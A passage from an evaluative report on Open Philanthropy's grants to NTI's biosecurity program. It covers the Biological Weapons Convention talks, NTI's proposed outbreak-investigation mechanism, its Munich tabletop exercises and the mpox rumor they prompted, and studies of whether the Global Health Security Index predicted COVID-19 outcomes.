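One aim of the November 2018 grant was to strengthen the BWC, but Open Philanthropy didn't mention verification or name any change to the treaty that it hoped to see. Only governments can agree on new rules, so NTI couldn't realistically have fixed the treaty on its own, but the grant could pay for ideas and access to diplomats.

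NTI's ideas on transparency are modest. BWC members have agreed to submit "confidence-building measures," which are reports on their relevant laboratories and activities. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix wrote that nonprofits could build practical reporting tools and point out where governments could improve these reports. Nonprofits could also explain the science to delegations, many of which have few staff. This would help countries that want to comply but lack the people, though it would do little about a government that hides a program, because governments write their own reports.

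NTI has also asked why a state would want biological weapons. They are potentially devastating and cheap, but slow and unpredictable in use. In a 2024 collection of NTI essays, Paxton argued that a government's interest in them depends on larger goals, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime, and changes as those goals change. If so, diplomats may be able to remove a motive even when inspectors can't find a laboratory. But Paxton also wrote that intent is hard to read and to alter.

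### The talks since 2022

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty on seven topics, one of which was compliance and verification. They also asked it to design two permanent bodies with no inspection role, one to advise on science and technology and the other to arrange cooperation and assistance between members.

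The group has come close to a deal but has not reached one. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and added a session in February 2026. On the second day of its August session, 90.6% of the draft had provisional approval. That figure overstates the progress, because countries can withdraw their approval of any paragraph if they don't accept the whole draft, and the rest contains most of the hard questions.

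The group works by consensus, so one country can block the result. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. CBW Events reported that in August the United States questioned wording about "legally binding" verification and opposed letting donors that are not BWC members contribute money, while every other delegation that spoke on funding wanted a wider pool of donors. The United States also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China supports. Exporting and importing countries still disagreed about controls on transferring biological materials and equipment.

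The August session ended with only a procedural report (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The group's last five working days are December 7 to 11, 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. The chair warned in August that some measures might have to wait until the one after that, in 2032, unless the group finds a way for the 2027 conference to put them into effect at once.

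Jake Jordan, the head of NTI | bio, told NTI in August that the 2027 conference was an opportunity to strengthen the treaty, deter misuse and explore how new AI capabilities could help. NTI's proposal for investigating outbreaks would use AI to combine public health data with satellite images, financial transactions and social media. Similar software might help BWC members notice suspicious patterns, such as unusual construction at a laboratory. Members would still disagree about what the laboratory was for, and the United States has already resisted binding verification.

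### Who investigates an outbreak of unknown origin?

NTI calls this proposal the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM). The UN Secretary-General could create it without the consent of every BWC member.

The JAM is meant to fill a gap between two parts of the UN system. WHO investigates natural outbreaks, but if it looked into a possible weapons attack, it could lose the trust of its members, which it needs for its public health work. The UN Secretary-General can investigate biological attacks, but only after a state formally alleges that someone used a weapon. NTI's white paper *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* says that no state has ever done so for biological weapons, probably because the accusation is so serious and the evidence is hard to collect. Neither process is suited to cases where nobody knows whether an outbreak came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack, as happened with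 COVID-19.

The JAM would have a small permanent staff in the Secretary-General's office, a list of experts to call on, and a liaison officer from WHO. An investigation would go roughly like this:

1. WHO begins with its usual public health inquiry. If the outbreak is clearly natural, the JAM stays out.
2. If the origin is unclear, the Secretary-General asks the JAM to establish the facts. NTI wants it ready to start within 48 hours.
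3. The JAM analyzes the available data and, if necessary, arranges a visit using the staff and transport of WHO or the UN.
4. If the outbreak turns out to be natural, WHO takes over again. If it looks deliberate, a state can make a formal allegation, which allows the Secretary-General to open a weapons investigation. After an accident, the Secretary-General decides what to do.

NTI argues that this would also deter attackers, who would be more likely to get caught.

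The JAM is weakest at its last step, which depends on a state making an allegation. NTI concedes in a footnote that if no state is willing to do so, even with the JAM's evidence, the outcome will be the same as it is today. NTI says in another footnote that getting a team safely into the field would probably take weeks, so the 48-hour goal can only apply to desk work.

Getting inspectors into a country is another problem. In *Identifying Outbreak Origins*, Korol shows how the JAM might have worked in a fictional pandemic. Inspectors go to a secret laboratory in the country responsible and find a weapons program, but Korol doesn't explain why that country would let them in.

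No government seems to have rejected the JAM by name, but several objected to the same kind of inquiry into COVID-19. In 2021, negotiators removed the word "investigation" from a WHO resolution to meet objections from China and its allies, according to Health Policy Watch's *Fresh Calls From Washington on SARS-CoV2 Virus Origins Investigation*. China later rejected WHO's plan for further work on the virus's origins. Moving such inquiries to another office would protect WHO from these disputes but wouldn't make governments more willing to share data.

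Some experts have supported NTI's diagnosis. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said in 2021 that WHO's mandate was too narrow for an independent investigation (Health Policy Watch's *China Defends Investigation Into Coronavirus Origin*). At a meeting in Vienna in 2022, James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute pointed out that the UN was already expanding its existing capabilities, although he also saw value in new methods. It is therefore fair to ask whether a new unit is worth the diplomatic effort. NTI answers that the JAM would mostly connect existing bodies. WHO has an advisory group on the origins of pathogens, but NTI objects that the group can only advise and has no field staff.

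The JAM remains a proposal. NTI prefers that the Secretary-General set it up without a General Assembly vote, but says this would also need broad support from member states. NTI has presented the idea to diplomats in Geneva, Vienna, Berlin and New York, and wrote that a key open question was still how to build a coalition.

### The Munich exercises

The JAM came out of a series of tabletop exercises that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions as a fictional crisis unfolds. The 2019 exercise led NTI to propose a permanent UN official to coordinate the response to deliberate attacks. The February 2020 exercise, held early in the COVID-19 pandemic, centered on whether a fictional outbreak was an accident or an attack. NTI first recommended the JAM in the report that followed.

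The third exercise, held online in March 2021, is the best documented. In *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021) thanked Open Philanthropy and wrote that the exercise and report "would not have been possible" without it. The 19 participants included the heads of China's and Africa's public health agencies, WHO's emergencies chief, the UN's top disarmament official and the chief executive of Twist Bioscience. They watched short fictional news videos about a monkeypox outbreak in an invented country, Brinia, and discussed what to do at each stage.

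| Date in the story | What participants learned | Main subject of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2022 | 1,421 cases and 4 deaths in Brinia; the virus resists vaccines | International warnings |
| January 10, 2023 | 70 million cases in 83 countries; places that acted early are doing better | When governments should act |
| May 10, 2023 | 480 million cases; terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory | Oversight of dual-use research |
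| December 1, 2023 | 3.2 billion cases and 271 million deaths | Paying for preparedness |

The main findings were that the world lacked a good warning system, countries needed plans with set triggers for early action, oversight of risky research was weak, and many countries could not afford to prepare. NTI recommended a graded WHO alert system, the JAM, an international fund, and an organization to reduce risks from new biotechnology. IBBIS now partly fills the role of that organization.

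The exercise is weak evidence for these recommendations. Yassif and colleagues wrote them afterwards without asking the participants to endorse them, and NTI had proposed the JAM a year earlier. NTI also wrote the scenario, so it exposed the gaps that NTI already wanted to close. The exercises were better suited to getting busy, powerful people to spend a few hours on a problem they might otherwise ignore.

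A fourth exercise, in February 2022, was about an engineered cattle virus that spreads to people and kills more than 120 million. NTI (2022) counted 19 participants, while Korol gives 22.

### The monkeypox rumor

In the 2021 story, terrorists release the virus on May 15, 2022. In early May 2022, real cases of monkeypox (now usually called mpox) began to appear in countries where it was not endemic. Social media users presented NTI's report as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. By May 23, people had shared links to the report and its web page more than 30,000 times, according to *‘The Next Pandemic’* (Cohen and Decker, 2022). The Russian state outlet RT spread the claims, and the American broadcaster Glenn Beck featured the exercise on his show.

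NTI replied that the timing was pure coincidence. Its advisers had offered a range of pathogens, and it picked monkeypox partly because it differed from the virus that causes COVID-19. Nigeria had had a monkeypox outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States both found cases in 2021, so it was not an obscure choice. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022), an independent fact-check, found no evidence that the 2022 outbreak was planned.

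The real outbreak was also very different from the fictional one. By August 10, 2022, WHO had counted 27,814 confirmed cases and 11 deaths, and NTI had seen no compelling evidence that the virus was engineered. Still, NTI could have foreseen some of the trouble, because conspiracy theorists had already used a 2019 coronavirus exercise, run by other organizations, to claim that COVID-19 was planned. A scenario without real calendar dates would have served the participants just as well and made the coincidence less striking.

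## What outside evidence is there that the money made a difference?

Two of the eight grants, totaling $4,033,632, paid for planning and creating the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The index produced numbers that an outsider can test, which meetings, guidance and treaty proposals rarely do. The test came quickly because COVID-19 spread around the world shortly after the first edition appeared in October 2019.

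Open Philanthropy hoped that public scores would pressure governments that neglected health security and show funders where the gaps were. WHO already had a scoring system, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), but countries took part voluntarily, and Open Philanthropy thought a country could score well on it and still be unprepared for a pandemic. In 2017 it had not settled whether the Index would measure preparedness better than the JEE, or whether there was enough public data to support the Index.

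### How the Index scores a country

NTI built the Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that did the scoring. For the 2019 edition, the company's analysts answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. The answers fed into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators, then six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, which includes conditions such as political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

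A country's overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of its scores in the six categories. In 2019 the risk environment category probably had less weight than the others. Luxembourg scored far higher in that category than in any other, and its overall score of 43.8 was about two points below the plain average of all six. The team changed the method for the 2021 edition, which weights the categories equally.

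The 2019 edition concluded that no country was fully prepared. The average score was 40.2, and even high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. New Zealand scored 54.0 and tied for 35th place.

### The first comparisons with COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index did poorly in early comparisons with countries' COVID-19 results. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on reported cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of May 15, 2020, and averaged each country's four ranks. New Zealand came first on this average, the United States 32nd and the Netherlands last. Countries that ranked higher on the Index tended to do worse, with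 a rank correlation of −0.41.

This measure was crude. The data listed more recoveries than cases for New Zealand, and using a single date in May 2020 favored countries that the virus had reached late.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, looked at how soon countries found their first COVID-19 case and how many people died. Among the 26 countries that had reported cases imported from China by February 20, 2020, the amount of air travel from China explained the timing much better than the Index did. Deaths per million up to July 1 were somewhat higher in countries with higher Index scores (a correlation of 0.31), but the score did not predict deaths in a model that included the share of people aged 65 and over.

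They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the Index and the JEE, which partly answers Open Philanthropy's question from 2017. The Index ranked countries much as the JEE did, and its clearest advantage was that it covered more countries, since only 96 had completed a JEE.

### What changed when researchers adjusted the deaths

High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. They also count their dead more completely. Both differences bias comparisons of death rates against them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case, with and without adjustments for these differences. Before the adjustments, higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths. The association disappeared after adjusting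 for incomplete reporting. After also adjusting for age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

Timing also made the early studies' results for Europe misleading. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union. The correlation between scores and COVID-19 deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

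The most favorable large study is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They covered 183 countries and used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a normal year would bring, for 2020 and 2021. For each country they calculated a ratio:

excess deaths ÷ the deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the U.S. rate

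A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American death rates. Higher scores were weakly correlated with more excess deaths before the age adjustment, but with fewer after it (a correlation of −0.39). After adjusting for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79. This analysis used scores from the 2021 edition, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.

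The United States remained an outlier. Despite having the highest score, it had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

This study warrants caution because three of its eight authors worked at NTI, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had led the Johns Hopkins side of the Index. The result also depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center that models health data. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the link between overall scores and deaths disappeared. They argue that those two sources rely more on officially reported deaths, which badly understate the toll in countries with low scores. This is plausible, but for most of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia all three estimates come from statistical models, so the finding is least secure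 where scores are lowest.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME data adjusted for under-reporting but reached a different result. The researchers studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and examined the infection rate and the share of infected people who died separately. After adjusting for age, income, altitude, obesity and other factors, they found no meaningful link between either outcome and the Index or other measures of preparedness. Trust between citizens, trust in government and low corruption were all associated with fewer infections.

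The disagreement may depend on how much of the Index simply reflects a country's wealth and the quality of its institutions. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the advanced economies, and within the emerging ones, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. The evidence from Ledesma and colleagues fits this reading, because the risk environment was the category most strongly related to deaths, and the only one of the six whose relation held under all three sets of estimates. NTI | bio and health ministries also have less influence over the risk environment than over any other category.

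Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income and found no significant link between deaths and the parts of the Index closest to NTI | bio's own work (biosecurity, biosafety and oversight of dual-use research). This is little evidence about whether that work is useful, because secure laboratories help stop outbreaks from starting, and nobody would expect them to save many lives once a virus has spread.

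Some support for the Index comes from outcomes other than COVID-19 deaths. In *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) compared childhood vaccination before and during the pandemic in 191 countries. They estimated that countries scoring 57 or more avoided an average fall in coverage of 0.91 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2022. Only 22 countries scored that high, and 19 of them were high-income. Headley and colleagues adjusted for income group, but they chose 57 after trying every possible cutoff, which makes a chance finding more likely.

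### The reply from the Index's team

The Index's team replied to the early critics in 2021. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues argued that the Index lists the capacities a country could use in an emergency but cannot predict whether its leaders will use them. They compared it to an inspection of a building's fire alarms, which are worth having even if the people inside ignore them.

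Rose and colleagues measured excess deaths per person in up to 128 countries, at four points between 100 and 500 days after the first case. Low corruption, social cohesion and being an island had the strongest protective effects. None of these was a separate measure of preparedness in the 2019 Index. Countries that had practiced their response plans had slightly more deaths at 100 days. To their credit, Rose and colleagues published these unflattering results about their own product and recommended adding more social and political measures to later editions.

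The reply is partly fair, because nobody should have read a score of 83.5 as a forecast of how the United States would act in 2020. But it also makes the Index hard to prove wrong, since its defenders can credit good outcomes to preparedness and blame bad ones on leaders. And if leadership and trust matter that much, a government could raise its score considerably without making its people much safer.

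None of these studies tests whether the scores changed what governments do, which was Open Philanthropy's main hope. Rose and colleagues remark that, according to media reports, New Zealand chose a COVID-19 strategy that avoided straining the weak points the Index had identified. This is the nearest thing to evidence, but New Zealand's officials could have known about those weak points without the Index.

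### The Africa Health Security Index

The Index now has a regional successor. According to NTI's *Africa Health Security Index*, NTI | bio, Brown University's Pandemic Center, Economist Enterprise and the Science for Africa Foundation developed it with universities in South Africa and Tunisia, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. The scores in NTI's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026) include 60.3 for Senegal, 57.2 for Nigeria and 25.2 for Guinea-Bissau.

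Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), published on July 22, states its main finding in its title. The full title adds that biosecurity and biosafety "remain critically low." That is a sobering result seven years after the African Union launched its biosecurity initiative with NTI's help, though it doesn't show how much worse things would have been without the initiative. These findings may also be too optimistic, because NTI collected the data between June 2025 and January 2026 and warned that they may not fully reflect recent cuts in American and European aid.

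That another large funder wanted a new edition is modest evidence that the Index is useful to people who allocate money.

### Who has assessed the wider program?

In 2018, NTI described Open Philanthropy as a funder that tracks the results of its grants and publishes the findings. On its pages for the NTI grants, Open Philanthropy mostly describes what the money was for, though it recorded on the page for the July 2018 award that the planning grant had produced a framework and data from four countries. It renewed its support several times, which suggests that it was satisfied, but the renewals don't give outsiders any results to check.

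The most prominent outside endorsement comes from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It recommended NTI | bio to donors in *Nuclear Threat Initiative’s Global Biological Policy and Programs*, written while Beth Cameron still led the program. The report cited NTI's record on nuclear weapons, its well-connected staff, its planned projects and several completed ones. One completed project gave nongovernmental donors a way to pay into a fund that keeps the Biological Weapons Convention's small UN staff running when governments pay late. The convention's annual budget was about $1.5 million, and the UN had struggled to keep those staff on full-year contracts.

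The Founders Pledge recommendation is weak independent evidence. The first reason Founders Pledge gave was that Open Philanthropy, its research partner, rated NTI | bio among the best biosecurity organizations in the world. It thanked current and former Open Philanthropy staff for their research, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. It also quoted the 2017 grant write-up, which relied in part on Yassif's opinion. Much of the detail about completed projects came from NTI. Founders Pledge had largely adopted Open Philanthropy's view, though a donor who read both organizations' pages might think they had reached it separately.

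Founders Pledge did more new research for its recommendation of IBBIS, the Geneva body that took over DNA screening. In *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, its researchers said they had interviewed experts and policymakers and reviewed IBBIS's approach. They were confident that IBBIS would concentrate on the most extreme risks, partly because of Piers Millett's background, and they advised donors to give it unrestricted money for its first three years. But they also counted NTI | bio's role in creating IBBIS in its favor, so their case relied partly on the earlier recommendation. Because IBBIS was new, the assessment considered what it might do and couldn't measure results.

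Founders Pledge did not quantify the benefits in either case, for example by estimating how much a donation would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That is understandable, because any estimate would rest on guesses about very rare events. SoGive's critique of NTI's reserves was more independent and much less favorable, but it was about whether NTI needed money, not whether its biosecurity work succeeded.

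### What would have happened without the grants?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy expected the program to find project money elsewhere but little general support, and what is known about the other donors fits that expectation.

The Index is the clearest case. NTI said in 2017 that the Robertson Foundation had added to the planning grant, and by July 2018 the Gates Foundation had given $250,000. Robertson's amount isn't public, but Open Philanthropy provided about 94% of the funding whose amounts are. Without Open Philanthropy's money, NTI might have produced a smaller Index or a later one, but there is little sign that anyone else was ready to pay for an index covering 195 countries. Gates gave more once the Index existed. The Gates Foundation's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2023) records $1,000,618 over 28 months for building health security capacity around the world. That is about an eighth of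 what Open Philanthropy awarded the biosecurity program in the same year.

Other parts of the program had more potential funders. Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for the Global Biosecurity Dialogue from the start, so some version of it could well have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy. DNA companies had their own reasons to support screening rules, but less reason to pay for the Common Mechanism, free software that their competitors could also use, so it is harder to imagine without a donor. Funding for staff salaries and unrestricted funding would probably have been the hardest to replace, because governments and foundations generally prefer to fund a defined project.

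Payments in tax filings that probably correspond to Open Philanthropy's grants to NTI averaged $4.4 million a year from 2020 to 2023, roughly a fifth of NTI's total spending. Biosecurity is only one part of NTI, so Open Philanthropy's share of that program must have been considerably larger. These totals don't separate biological from nuclear work, so the exact share can't be calculated from them.

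In an interview for *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, an anonymous former senior U.S. policymaker said that work on such risks would go unfunded without philanthropists. The guide exists to encourage giving, and the statement is testimony about the field, not evidence about NTI. According to Founders Pledge, one of the guide's two outside reviewers was Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, who had investigated the $8 million grant to NTI.

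NTI had reserves that could have covered part of the biosecurity budget, which makes it harder to tell how much difference the grants made. Open Philanthropy would also probably have spent much of the $29.5 million on other biosecurity groups if it had turned NTI down. It was committed to the field and had funded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security before it gave NTI anything for the Index. Judged against that alternative, the grants were justified only if NTI | bio achieved more than those groups could have with the same money, and none of the assessments makes that comparison.
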